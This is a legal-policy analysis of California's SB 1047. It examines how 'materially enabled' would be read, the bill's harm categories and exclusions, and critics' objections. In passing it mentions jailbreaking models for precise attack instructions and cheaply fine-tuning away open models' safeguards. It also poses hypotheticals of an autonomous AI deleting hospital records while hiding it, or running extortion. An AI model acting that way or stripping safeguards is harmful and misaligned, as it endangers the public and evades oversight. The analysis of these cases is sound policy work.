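
If a model raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 3% and the attack succeeds, it would probably have succeeded without the model, so the model fails the necessity reading. The model probably satisfies the contribution reading, because making success 50% more likely is more than trivial help. But if a judge added the last sentence of CACI 430, the model would fail that test too. Whether the help is substantial is the hardest to judge, because the relative increase is large but the absolute increase is only one percentage point. An increase that small would not ordinarily make something "substantially"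 more likely, though a court might treat it more seriously if the attack could kill thousands of people.

The necessity and substantial-help readings lead to different results for the skilled group. The model raises this group's chance of success by 30 percentage points, far more than in the first two cases, but any particular success is still slightly more likely than not to have happened without the model. The necessity reading therefore tends to excuse help to attackers who were already dangerous.

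The values of p0 and p1 also depend on the period they cover. For the group that could build a weapon in five years without a model and in six months with one, p0 and p1 might both be close to 100% over ten years, and the model would seem to make no difference. Over one year, p0 is close to zero and nearly every success depends on the model. A court that adopted the necessity reading would have had to decide which period to use.

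### Which reading fits the bill best

Substantial help seems the best reading of the bill, though not by a wide margin.

The wording of the definition slightly favors reading "materially enabled" to include some harms for which the model was not a but-for cause. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and if "materially enabled" required but-for causation, the word "caused" would already have covered most of those cases. The argument is not decisive, because "caused" could refer to models that act alone and "materially enabled" to models that people use. But "enable" also suggests more than "contribute". The bill used "materially contribute" in a separate exclusion, for cases in which a covered model is combined with other software and adds little to what that software can do. The different verb suggests that a model could contribute to a harm without materially enabling it.

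The exclusion for public information is some evidence against the necessity reading. It refers to harms "caused or materially enabled by" such information, so the drafters apparently thought that information could materially enable a harm even if the attacker might well have found it without the model. But they may have added the exclusion only as a precaution. They evidently accepted some redundancy, since another exclusion, for harms that the developer's own activities did not cause or materially enable, largely repeats the definition.

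The duties that applied before release are better evidence. They required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of materially enabling a critical harm before there was any attack or known attacker. It is natural to ask whether a model was necessary for a particular disaster after it has happened, but beforehand it makes more sense to ask how much easier or more likely the model would make such disasters.

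The sponsors' explanation could support any of the three readings. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* excused a developer if the attacker could "just as easily" have managed without its model, which points to substantial help. It also mentioned access that "didn't help", which, taken alone, might mean that any real help was enough. Both the overview and the sponsors' later section-by-section summary referred to ordinary tort law, which in California normally means a but-for test. The "just as easily" example is the most specific, but a court would not have given any of these statements much weight because the sponsors were advocates, not legislators.

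The main difficulty for the substantial-help reading is the bill's history. The March text that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed included the words "significantly more difficult". The Legislature later dropped them, and a court might have hesitated to read the same requirement into "materially". But the Assembly committee removed the words for other reasons. It showed no interest in making developers responsible for slight help, and adding "materially" in August would have been an odd way to do that.

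Even under the substantial-help reading, necessity could still have mattered when the Attorney General sought money. The bill's largest penalties were for a violation that "causes" death, injury or property loss, or that poses an imminent threat to public safety, and "causes" would probably have required the ordinary but-for test. A court could therefore have held that a model materially enabled the skilled group's attack but refused to award damages for the deaths, because the attack would probably have succeeded without the model.

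## Which harms and which kinds of help did the definition leave out?

A model could give someone substantial help with a terrible crime without the result being a critical harm under SB 1047, because the result also had to fit one of four categories. The categories differed in how bad the outcome had to be and in what an AI had to do to bring it about. All four required that a covered model or its derivative had caused or materially enabled the harm, so the table omits that requirement.

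| Category | Outcome | What an AI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | Nothing more specific |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it |
| Autonomous conduct | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Act with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a certain kind of crime if a human did it |
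| Other grave harms | Severity comparable to the first three | Nothing more specific |

The California Legislature never defined "mass casualties". In ordinary use, "casualties" covers the injured as well as the dead, so a nerve-agent attack that killed five people and hospitalized 2,000 would probably have qualified. It is less clear whether an attack that injured thirty people would have.

### Weapons

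The first category did not limit the kind of help. A model could contribute by designing a pathogen, finding a supplier that did not check its customers, working out why a batch had failed, or calculating how the wind would carry a gas. The category covered the "creation or use" of a weapon, so material help with a single stage was enough. Even general help, such as teaching a novice laboratory technique, could have qualified.

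The first category covered a much narrower range of outcomes, because it had no alternative threshold based on financial damage. If terrorists contaminated a port with a radioactive device and closed it for a year, at a cost of $10 billion but with no injuries, the category would not have applied. It also required a weapon, and a company that used a model to design a virus for research and then accidentally released it would not obviously have created one.

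The first category also left out ordinary explosives and guns. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 300 people, the attack could have counted only under a later category, most likely the catch-all.

### Cyberattacks and "precise instructions"

For cyberattacks, the model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for conducting it. Many useful kinds of help probably didn't meet that standard, such as explaining in general terms how a power grid's control systems work or suggesting which utility had the weakest defenses.

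It is less obvious how the phrase applied to software. If a model wrote a program that could shut down a water system and a person ran it, a court would probably have counted the program as instructions, even though the person conducted the attack and the model supplied a tool, not instructions in the everyday sense. A program is a set of exact instructions for a computer, and it would be odd to cover a model that described the program in detail but not one that wrote it.

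A model could also "conduct" an attack while a person directed it. An AI agent is a model that can operate software and carry out a task over many steps. If a user named a target and an agent did the rest, the agent conducted the attack. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* mentions only the other half of the category, precise instructions, which makes the category look smaller than it was.

The critical infrastructure category covered only attacks on systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". It would have excluded an attack on a power grid in Texas unless California depended on that grid. It probably would also have excluded the theft of $600 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. No other category had a geographic limit in its wording.

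Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the beginning, thought that "precise instructions" excluded very little. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that people could get around the safeguards on nearly all existing models and obtain such instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Courts would decide whether the instructions were "precise", and he considered that process inherently unpredictable.

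An attack counted as a critical harm only if it resulted in mass casualties or $500 million of damage and the model had materially enabled that result. Ball's article mistakenly treats providing instructions for an attack as a critical harm in itself. Someone could have jailbroken a 2024 model into writing twenty precise steps for attacking a dam, but if the steps did not work, there would have been no critical harm.

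People on both sides of the argument over amendments doubted that existing models could do much more than this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could cause a critical harm. In a July 23 letter asking for changes to the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote that current systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm.

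This answers Ball's claim about the models of 2024 well, but not his complaint about the wording. As models improved, more of their instructions would work, and cases would start to depend on the meaning of "precise". It could mean complete enough to follow without solving any hard problem, or tailored to a particular target. A general guide to breaking into a common type of industrial controller might be precise in the first sense but not the second. The first sense seems better, because a complete guide is dangerous whichever utility the attacker picks, but a developer assessing its model before release would have had to guess which sense applied.

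Still, the phrase made the bill narrower than the June draft had been, so deleting it would have made Ball's problem worse.

### Models acting on their own

The third category covered damage caused by an AI model's own conduct. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and do something that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted.

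Crimes defined outside California's Penal Code did not count. The state's main drug offenses, for example, are in its Health and Safety Code. If a model ran an illegal drug business by itself and many customers died, the deaths would have counted only if the model's conduct also amounted to manslaughter or another Penal Code crime.

The comparison with a human criminal is hard to apply. Under the June draft, the test was whether the conduct would be a felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", so a court could have assumed a guilty mind. The final text dropped those words. Suppose a model managing a hospital network deletes all the network's records. A human who did this would have committed a crime if they did it on purpose, but not if they made an honest mistake. A court could still assume intent, in which case nearly any destructive act would pass the test. Otherwise,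 it would have to decide whether a piece of software had been reckless.

A court might have compromised by asking what a human who took the same steps with the same information would most likely have been thinking. Under that approach, a model that disabled the backups first and then concealed the deletion would meet the test, but a model that misread an ambiguous command would not.

The model that acted did not have to be a covered model. The category referred only to "an artificial intelligence model", while the definition's opening words required a covered model or its derivative to have caused or materially enabled the harm. For example, a covered model could have enabled a harm in this category by writing the software for a small drone-piloting model that then attacked people by itself.

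The category also did not require a model to go against anyone's wishes. In *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user ChristianKl describes an automated system that makes fake pornographic images of people, emails them to demand money and publishes the images if they refuse to pay. A person would have set up the system, but it could then run with very little supervision, and extortion is a Penal Code crime. If 500,000 victims each paid $1,000, they would lose $500 million in total.

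I would expect the bill to have let those payments be added together, because "conduct" can easily refer to a whole campaign. A developer might still have objected that the cyberattack category expressly included a "series" of attacks, while this one had no matching phrase.

Another user, RamblinDash, points out that the victims' distress would not have counted toward the total, because the category listed only death, great bodily injury, and damage to or loss of property.

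The third category also covered conduct that would amount to soliciting a crime or aiding and abetting it. The obvious case is a model that, unprompted, persuades its users to set fires. A chatbot that answers a user's questions about building a truck bomb is a harder case. No employee reads the answers before they go out, so someone could argue that the chatbot aided a murder with limited human oversight. If that argument succeeded, the third category would cover most of the help that the first two left out, including imprecise help with cyberattacks.

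The bill's clause on models acting with limited human oversight included aiding and abetting, but it probably would not have covered a model that answered a user's questions about committing a crime. The user arguably provides oversight by directing the conversation and deciding what to do with each answer, and aiding and abetting requires an intent to help the crime succeed. However, the bill did not specify whose oversight mattered.

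### The catch-all

The fourth category covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the first three. The bill had contained a version of it since the spring, and the Assembly committee tightened it slightly in June by replacing "threats" with "harms". Supporters tended not to mention it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the sponsors' website, lists only the other three kinds of harm. So does *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* (2024), a briefing by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks.

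Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove this "vague catch-all" and to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security objectives. It wanted the exclusion so that companies would not be liable when the government used force lawfully. The Legislature did neither. The provision in the final bill closest to that exclusion lifted the safety duties where they would "strictly conflict" with a developer's federal contract.

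The case for keeping the catch-all is that the other categories had arbitrary gaps. Without it, a cyberattack that cost $500 million and hurt nobody would have been a critical harm, but the truck bomb that killed 300 people and the $10 billion contamination of a port would not. Such gaps are hard to avoid in any list of disasters, especially for a technology whose uses are still changing.

The wording was also limited because courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Mass unemployment or widespread false election stories might be very serious, but neither is much like a weapon attack, sabotage or a violent crime. On the LessWrong thread, the user RobertM offered to bet at two to one that courts would not treat AI-generated child pornography as comparable to the listed harms, and another user, RamblinDash, found it hard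 to imagine a court accepting something so different in kind.

Another user replied that California courts had read the word "fish" to include bees in the state's endangered species law. RamblinDash answered that the statute itself defined "fish" to include invertebrates, so the courts were following the text. That seems right, so the example is a poor guide to how a court would treat an undefined phrase. None of these users wrote as a legal authority, but their exchange shows the real uncertainty, which is whether "comparable severity" meant only an equally large harm or also a similar type of harm.

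Anthropic's complaint is stronger when applied to the kind of help. The catch-all set a minimum severity for the harm but did not specify what the model had to do. If a model gave vague but valuable advice to someone who then did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the cyberattack category would not apply, because the advice was not precise. If the Attorney General had relied on the catch-all instead, a court would probably have rejected the argument, since accepting it would have left the words "precise instructions" with almost no effect. For the same reason, the catch-all would probably not have covered a $400 million cyberattack, even though $400 million is arguably "comparable" to $500 million.

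For harms that the list did not address, such as a bombing, a court would have had no specific limit to protect, so any material help could have been enough.

### Information an ordinary person could find

A harm in one of the four categories did not count if any of three exclusions applied. The first excluded harms caused or materially enabled by information in a model's output, if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from public sources other than a covered model or its derivative. For example, if a model output a poison recipe that was also on the first page of search results, the resulting deaths would not have counted as a critical harm.

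Supporters explained this exclusion in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's briefing describes it as applying to information that is "already publicly available" and does not mention the ordinary person. On that description, the exclusion would protect a model that combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon, a case that the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said the exclusion did not cover. The sponsors' section-by-section summary refers to bioweapon "cookbooks" that people can easily find with Google.

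The final text supports the sponsors more than the briefing, but not conclusively. Its test was whether information was "accessible" to an ordinary person, not whether that person would understand it. Most people can download a virology paper, so a developer could have argued that everything in such papers was accessible and that its model had only explained it.

One answer is that the relevant information was the plan, which nobody had published, not the separate facts in the papers. Another is that adding "by an ordinary person" in August makes more sense if the information had to be usable by someone without special training. The June draft already required information to be "publicly accessible", so the addition would have changed very little if access meant only being able to obtain a document.

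"Ordinary person" could still describe people with very different levels of technical knowledge. If it meant someone who could not follow any technical language, hardly any information about weapons would have counted as accessible, and the exclusion would have covered almost nothing. The sponsors contrasted the ordinary person with people who have "highly specialized skills", but a chemistry undergraduate fits neither description well.

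The results are easier to predict for some kinds of output than for others:

- A model that repeats a widely available web page is within the exclusion.
- A model that explains the same page more clearly is probably within it too, if the facts on the page are what helped the attacker.
- A model that assembles scattered specialist findings into a workable method is probably outside it.
- A model that examines an attacker's failed experiment and identifies the mistake is almost certainly outside it, because no public source contains that answer.

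The second and third cases overlap, and critics could fairly object to drawing a line between them. A biology teacher who posted a clear synthesis online would have had no duties under the bill, while the developer of a model that wrote the same synthesis might have. One difference is that a model can adapt its explanation to each user and answer follow-up questions. Also, the teacher's synthesis would have been public once posted, so the exclusion would have covered a model that repeated it.

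The ordinary person was also an odd standard to apply to attackers with expert knowledge. A trained virologist might have used a model to get a method that he or she could have worked out from the papers in a week. The exclusion would not apply, because an ordinary person could not have done so. But falling outside the exclusion did not make a harm critical, and the developer could still have argued that its model had not materially enabled the attack, since the virologist hardly needed it.

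Suppose a model, without being asked, tells an angry user about a simple attack method that appears on many websites, and the user, who would never have thought to look for it, carries out the attack. The model may well have been a but-for cause, but the exclusion would still have protected the developer because it depended on whether the information was publicly available, not on whether the attacker would have found it.

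Read literally, the exclusion had a serious loophole. It covered harms "materially enabled by" public information, even if the model also gave other help. If a model gave an attacker a public recipe and then spent a month solving production problems that no public source addressed, the recipe would still have materially enabled the attack. The developer could then have claimed the whole harm was excluded. A court would almost certainly have rejected that claim, because most sophisticated weapons rely on some public information, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding the word "solely".

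### When the other source was also an AI

Information available only from covered models or their derivatives did not count as public, so two companies with equally dangerous models could not each have cited the other's model as the public source.

A smaller model, such as one that cost $60 million to train, was a source "other than a covered model", so the exclusion seems to have applied if an ordinary person could get the same information from it. This makes some sense, because restricting a covered model does little good if a model outside the bill gives the same answer. But the exclusion would have covered more information as training became cheaper and smaller models became more capable, since no agency could lower the $100 million threshold.

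In the LessWrong thread, RobertM and ChristianKl disagreed about what a smaller model makes "accessible". RobertM thought it fairly obvious that the exclusion included output from models that the bill didn't cover and that many ordinary people use. ChristianKl replied that a fake image of a particular person is not accessible information if no model has generated it yet. RobertM responded that, in the strictest sense, almost no interesting output has already been generated.

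RobertM's argument is stronger when a model provides facts or methods. Information can be accessible even if people have to ask for it, as when a library visitor must ask the librarian where to look. ChristianKl's argument is stronger for images, recordings and other things a model makes to order, because they are hard to describe as information that someone could have found elsewhere.

The treatment of smaller models also left a loophole for *distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. A derivative had to be a "copy" of a covered model, and a separately trained small model is not a copy. A covered model's dangerous knowledge could thus pass into a small model that anyone could download, and that knowledge would then have counted as public.

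The drafting slip in the definition of a derivative leads to an even stranger result. Under that definition, a $50,000 fine-tune appeared to produce neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Someone could cheaply strip the safeguards from a published covered model and post the result online. On a literal reading, the altered copy would have been an independent public source, and its existence would have excused the original. A court could have avoided this by holding that the altered copy was still a covered model because it had been trained above the original threshold.

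SB 53, the California bill that followed in 2025, dealt with most of these problems by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Models combined with other software

The second exclusion dealt with covered models that someone had combined with other software, which could include other AI models. A harm that the combination caused or materially enabled did not count as long as the covered model "did not materially contribute" to making the other software capable of it.

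The bill needed this exclusion because of how it defined a derivative. A copy of a covered model combined with other software was a derivative, even if the model was a minor part of the combination. For example, a criminal group might add a covered model to its hacking toolkit to translate ransom notes, then use the toolkit to shut down water systems across California. Read literally, the definition would make the whole toolkit a derivative that caused the harm, even though the model only translated. The exclusion removes this case, but it would not apply if the model also chose the targets and adjusted the attack when it met resistance.

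The wording fits that example well, but it is awkward for AI agents because the test was whether the model had added to the *other software's* ability to do harm. If an agent carried out an attack through an ordinary web browser, its developer could have argued that the browser was no more capable than before. That argument takes the words too literally. A browser cannot attack anything on its own, so a model that operates it skillfully does contribute to what it can do.

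### The developer's own contribution

The third exclusion covered harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. At first sight this looks circular, because the definition already included only harms that a model had caused or materially enabled.

The main definition required a link from a model to the harm, and the exclusion added a required link from the developer's acts to the harm. When a developer's own unmodified model did the damage, the second link followed almost automatically from the first, because the model would not have existed without the developer's "creation" of it.

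A model modified by someone else could materially enable a harm even if the original developer's release did not. Suppose an attacker downloads a covered model and spends $20 million fine-tuning it on private pathogen data, staying below the compute threshold for a new covered model. The derivative materially enables a biological attack, so the main definition applies. Suppose also that the dangerous ability came entirely from the private data, and the attacker could just as easily have started with one of several small free models. In that case, the original developer's release arguably did not materially enable the attack, and the exclusion would apply. This is close to the sponsors' example of a criminal who could have built a dangerous model from scratch.

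The list of acts was broad, and none of them had to be careless. It included "storage", so a developer could not escape responsibility just because someone had stolen the model from its servers. It also included "use", which covered a company that ran its model internally and never released it.

The Legislature later made the same connection more simply in SB 53. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in July 2025, its main definition included the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a separate exclusion was unnecessary.

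## Could almost any use of a model have counted?

Many opponents of SB 1047 believed it would make AI developers answer for almost anything people did with their models. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. A large AI model is a general-purpose tool, so it can help with nearly anything people do, including crimes.
2. Its developer cannot foresee every harmful use, let alone block it.
3. A law that counts harms a model "enables" therefore makes the developer answer for strangers' crimes.
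4. Developers will protect themselves by no longer publishing their models' weights.

Models are general-purpose tools, and no developer can foresee every use. Whether SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for strangers' crimes depends on its text, which changed twice while people were arguing that it would.

### Motors, web browsers and personal computers

Critics usually compared AI models to familiar tools. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, compared them to word processors, calculators and web browsers. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment he submitted on the bill in April 2024, he wrote that a model's creator, like a browser's developer, cannot prevent every harmful use. He predicted that if the law made the creators of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would create them.

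The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), an open letter he wrote after the Senate vote in May. He distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that nobody can tell by examining a motor whether a blender is safe. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng concluded that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology.

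Other critics objected to holding developers liable for what users did. In comments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, the California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm. It thought the bill would instead blame a developer who "could not foresee, let alone block," every conceivable harmful use. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published an August 7 letter to Senator Scott Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for downstream misuse. This would hurt smaller companies, she wrote, because they rely on advanced models that bigger companies have made available.

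Three more versions appeared after the August 15 amendments. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagined a similar bill around 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer. He thought modern computing would be worse as a result. In its August 23 alert, the California Chamber of Commerce imagined requiring engine makers to guarantee that nobody would ever build something unreasonably dangerous with a powerful engine. On the same day, Brooks (2024) wrote in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that nearly every digital technology can play a part in losses of $500 million. His examples were software libraries that criminals use in malware and messaging apps that they use for fraud. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its image generator.

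| Critic | Date in 2024 | Comparison or complaint | Harm standard at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | April | Word processors, calculators, web browsers | Hazardous capability |
| Ng | After the May Senate vote | Electric motors | Hazardous capability |
| California Chamber of Commerce | By June 18 | Uses that nobody can foresee or block | Hazardous capability |
| Lofgren | August 7 | Downstream misuse of open models | "Caused or enabled" |
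| Ball | After August 15 | Personal computers | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 23 | Engines | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Brooks | August 23 | Software libraries, messaging apps | "Caused or materially enabled" |

Only Lofgren was criticizing the June text, in which "enabled" had no qualifier. Howard and Ng were criticizing the spring text, but neither mentioned its "significantly more difficult" limit.

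Still, the limit would not have answered Ng's argument. Guided bombs would be much harder to build without electric motors, and cyberattacks would be impossible without computers. The law usually doesn't hold the makers of these tools responsible because they did nothing wrong by selling them, not because the tools contributed too little. The word "materially" could therefore exclude trivial help, but it could not exclude a general-purpose tool that was essential to a crime, even if its maker was not at fault.

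### Size of harm and reasonable care

Ng's imaginary law applies whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully, but SB 1047 applied only to critical harms. The great majority of crimes people might commit with a model would not have counted.

Brooks objected that the bill also covered "incremental and cumulative harms", and the Chamber objected that it covered "automated phishing campaigns". They were partly right. Like automated extortion, a phishing campaign that ran with little human oversight could have counted as a critical harm if it stole $500 million in total, though very few phishing campaigns steal close to that much.

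The size of the harm is a less useful limit before release, because a developer with millions of users cannot know which of them will cause a disaster. More importantly, though, the bill did not require developers to prevent every disaster.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a common claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their models would cause catastrophic harm. When Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called this "virtually impossible", the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

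The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not have foreseen every harm. The sponsors thus accepted the critics' point about foresight and used it as a reason to judge developers by whether they took reasonable care.

The bill required reasonable care, which is neither a guarantee nor automatic liability, but some critics continued to describe it in those terms. Brooks wrote that developers had to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated criminals had spent $10 million modifying it. In the Chamber's analogy, engine makers also have to give a guarantee and are "automatically liable" if something goes wrong.

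The Chamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not rule out a critical harm. It could be, because negligence law does not require people to eliminate risk. Companies sell ladders and chain saws, for example, knowing that some buyers will get hurt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, emphasizes in his *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care balances the burden of precautions against their benefits.

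The Chamber's question is harder to answer when the potential harm is enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, so a reasonable person might refuse to accept even a small risk of a pandemic. By that judgment, some releases would have been unlawful, but only because they were very dangerous, not because the model was a general-purpose tool.

Some critics claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings reports that the startup investor Y Combinator promoted this claim while the bill still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener replied that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury", since perjury requires knowingly stating something false. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

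Wiener also argued that developers of the largest models only had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce any dangers they found. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of the debate (2024), supporters said most developers had already agreed to basic testing and safety planning, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These commitments make it harder to claim that the duties were impossible to meet, though a company may reasonably promise to try something it would not want a court to enforce.

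### Anthropic's laptop argument

Developers would not have had to prevent every misuse, because the bill would have required only reasonable care. That doesn't explain why they should have had to prevent any misuse, since a motor maker has no duty to investigate what its customers are building.

In its July 23 letter asking for changes to the bill, Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan and carry out a mass attack, Anthropic wrote, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent such misuse. But a developer can, at least in principle, train an AI model not to take part in destructive behavior. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

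This is the best reply to the comparisons with motors and computers, because a model can respond differently to a chemistry student and to someone who says he wants to poison a crowd, whereas a motor works the same way whatever it is used for.

Anthropic wanted the bill amended to limit what the state could enforce before any harm occurred, and to make developers share liability for an actual catastrophe if a weakness in their safety plan had "materially contributed" to it. The August amendments instead used "materially" to describe the contribution of the model or the developer.

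Ng had already partly answered Anthropic in his letter. He pointed out that users regularly get around the safeguards on closed models, and that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Training a model to refuse is therefore not a complete solution, but Anthropic asked only for reasonable measures, and a measure can be reasonable even if some people get around it.

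Anthropic's argument is weaker in two situations. The first is when a request looks innocent. A model cannot refuse to help with an attack if the request involves only a routine email or a few lines of ordinary code, so its developer is in much the same position as the laptop manufacturer.

The other is when the developer publishes the model's weights. According to Brookings, committed people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Brooks compared the bill's requirement to trace models' actions to "asking a paper company to monitor what its customers choose to write or print". The final text was milder than he suggested, since it required only reasonable care to make actions traceable, and only "to the extent reasonably possible". But the comparison does fit a developer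 that has already published its model, so the developer's main choice is whether to publish it at all.

Ball accepted that AI might turn out to be nothing like the personal computer. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that if models became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not think this had happened by August 2024, and he wanted the law to respond to known facts. His disagreement with the bill's supporters was thus mainly about how dangerous models were and how long legislators should wait for evidence, which better wording could not have settled.

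### Three uses in one attack on a power grid

Suppose a criminal gang carries out a cyberattack on California's power grid and does $500 million of damage. In each of three versions of this story, a covered model gives the gang a different kind of help and nothing else.

| What the model did | Critical harm under the June text? | Critical harm under the final text? |
|---|---|---|
| Translated the gang's emails | Probably not, but arguable | Almost certainly not |
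| Debugged ordinary code | Arguable | Very unlikely |
| Wrote the working attack step by step | Yes, unless the steps were publicly accessible | Yes, unless an ordinary person could reasonably find the steps or the gang hardly needed them |

Suppose a gang used a covered model to translate its members' emails while planning a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The June text counted damage from such an attack if the model had "caused or enabled" it. If the members had no common language, someone could argue that the translations made their cooperation possible and so enabled the attack. The exception for publicly accessible information would not have helped the developer, because nobody had published translations of the gang's private emails. A sensible court would probably have rejected the argument, since the gang could have used any translation program. But the June text did not explicitly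 require a comparison with what the gang could have done without the model, so the court would have had to find that limit in the word "enabled" or in ordinary rules about causation.

Under the final text, the model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model that only translated messages about payments and meeting times would have done neither. The answer is less clear if one of the emails contained a complete plan for the attack, because the model would have output precise instructions, though it did not invent them. The developer could still argue that its model had not *materially* enabled the attack, since a free translation program would have done as well.

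**Debugging ordinary code.** Suppose the gang's program for copying files between its own computers keeps crashing, and the model finds the mistake. This contributes more directly than translation does, and it could even be a but-for cause if the gang would otherwise have given up. The Attorney General would therefore have had a plausible argument under the June text, although most programmers could have fixed the mistake in an afternoon.

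The final text would very probably have excluded this help even if the attack could not have gone ahead without it. The corrected program gives a computer precise instructions for copying files, not for attacking a power grid. But if the mistake had been in the program that carried out the attack, fixing it might have counted as providing precise instructions. If the gang showed the model only a few lines, there might have been no way to tell which program they came from.

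**Writing the attack.** If the model wrote a complete, working attack for people who could not have written it themselves, the damage would have been a critical harm under both texts. The developer's best argument under the final text would have been that the gang was expert enough to do the same work almost as easily without the model. That argument would have been weaker under the June text, which did not say how much a model had to help.

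The claim that almost any use could count was therefore a reasonable worry about the June text but a poor description of the final text's rule for cyberattacks. In that rule, the phrase "precise instructions" did more than the word "materially" to exclude everyday uses.

The rule for weapons had no similar phrase. If the gang had instead killed thousands of people with a nerve agent, "materially" would have been the main reason not to count translated emails or a repaired inventory program. Such help would almost certainly not count if the word meant substantial help, but this would be less certain if it meant any contribution that was more than trivial. So the critics' argument was stronger for weapons than for cyberattacks, even after August.

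Even if a court had read "enabled" very broadly, the reasonable-care standard would normally have protected the developer, because no developer can realistically stop its model from translating routine emails.

### Who still objected after August

Many people still opposed the bill after the August amendments, but few discussed the new wording about enabling. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who called the amendments "window dressing". It also describes an August 15 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from eight members of Congress, who worried that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models.

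In the same article, Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked who would evaluate whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and suggested it might be a government board. Under the bill, a court would have decided this in a lawsuit by the Attorney General, just as courts decide the same question in ordinary negligence cases.

Neither Brooks nor the Chamber mentioned the word "materially". Ball quoted the bill as covering risks of "causing or enabling a critical harm", a phrase that does not include the word.

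Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron, criticized even older wording in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation*, which she wrote while the bill was on Newsom's desk. She objected to the vagueness of "hazardous capabilities", a term the Assembly committee had proposed removing in June. She also described BERT, a 2018 Google language model, as a covered model, although it fell far below the bill's thresholds. But her objection that developers could be liable for other people's modifications did not depend on these mistakes.

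House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes Lofgren as saying that rules about AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. These final reasons for opposing the bill were also unrelated to the word "enable".

Most critics had probably never cared much about the exact wording. They objected to making a developer answer for someone else's crime, and an amendment about how much the model had to help did not address that. "Materially" may have satisfied those who had worried about slight contributions.

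### How much "materially" excluded

The amendment also left supporters with different ideas about how much a model had to help for the harm to count. Mowshowitz wrote that "materially" required a significant contribution, one that was "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". Elsewhere in the same guide he went further, writing that there "cannot have been alternative means" of causing the harm. The two standards give different results if an attacker could have succeeded without the model, but only years later.

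Mowshowitz used the stricter standard to dismiss the argument that VS Code, a popular code editor, can also help people hack computers. His conclusion is right under either standard, because a hacker could easily switch to another editor.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of the *Guide to SB 1047* proposed exempting any information that a human expert could obtain. The commenter argued that models should be allowed to write computer viruses because people already can. This rule would have been easier to apply than "materially", but it would have exempted much of the help the bill was meant to cover. Many would-be attackers have no expert willing to help them, and a model could take the expert's place. The commenter suggested that the exemption might apply only to cyberattacks, where the danger seemed smaller.

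### Open models that other people change

The critics' argument was strongest for open models. The California Chamber of Commerce gave the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that the original developer never used. The Chamber objected that the developer could be liable for the result despite having no part in building the new model.

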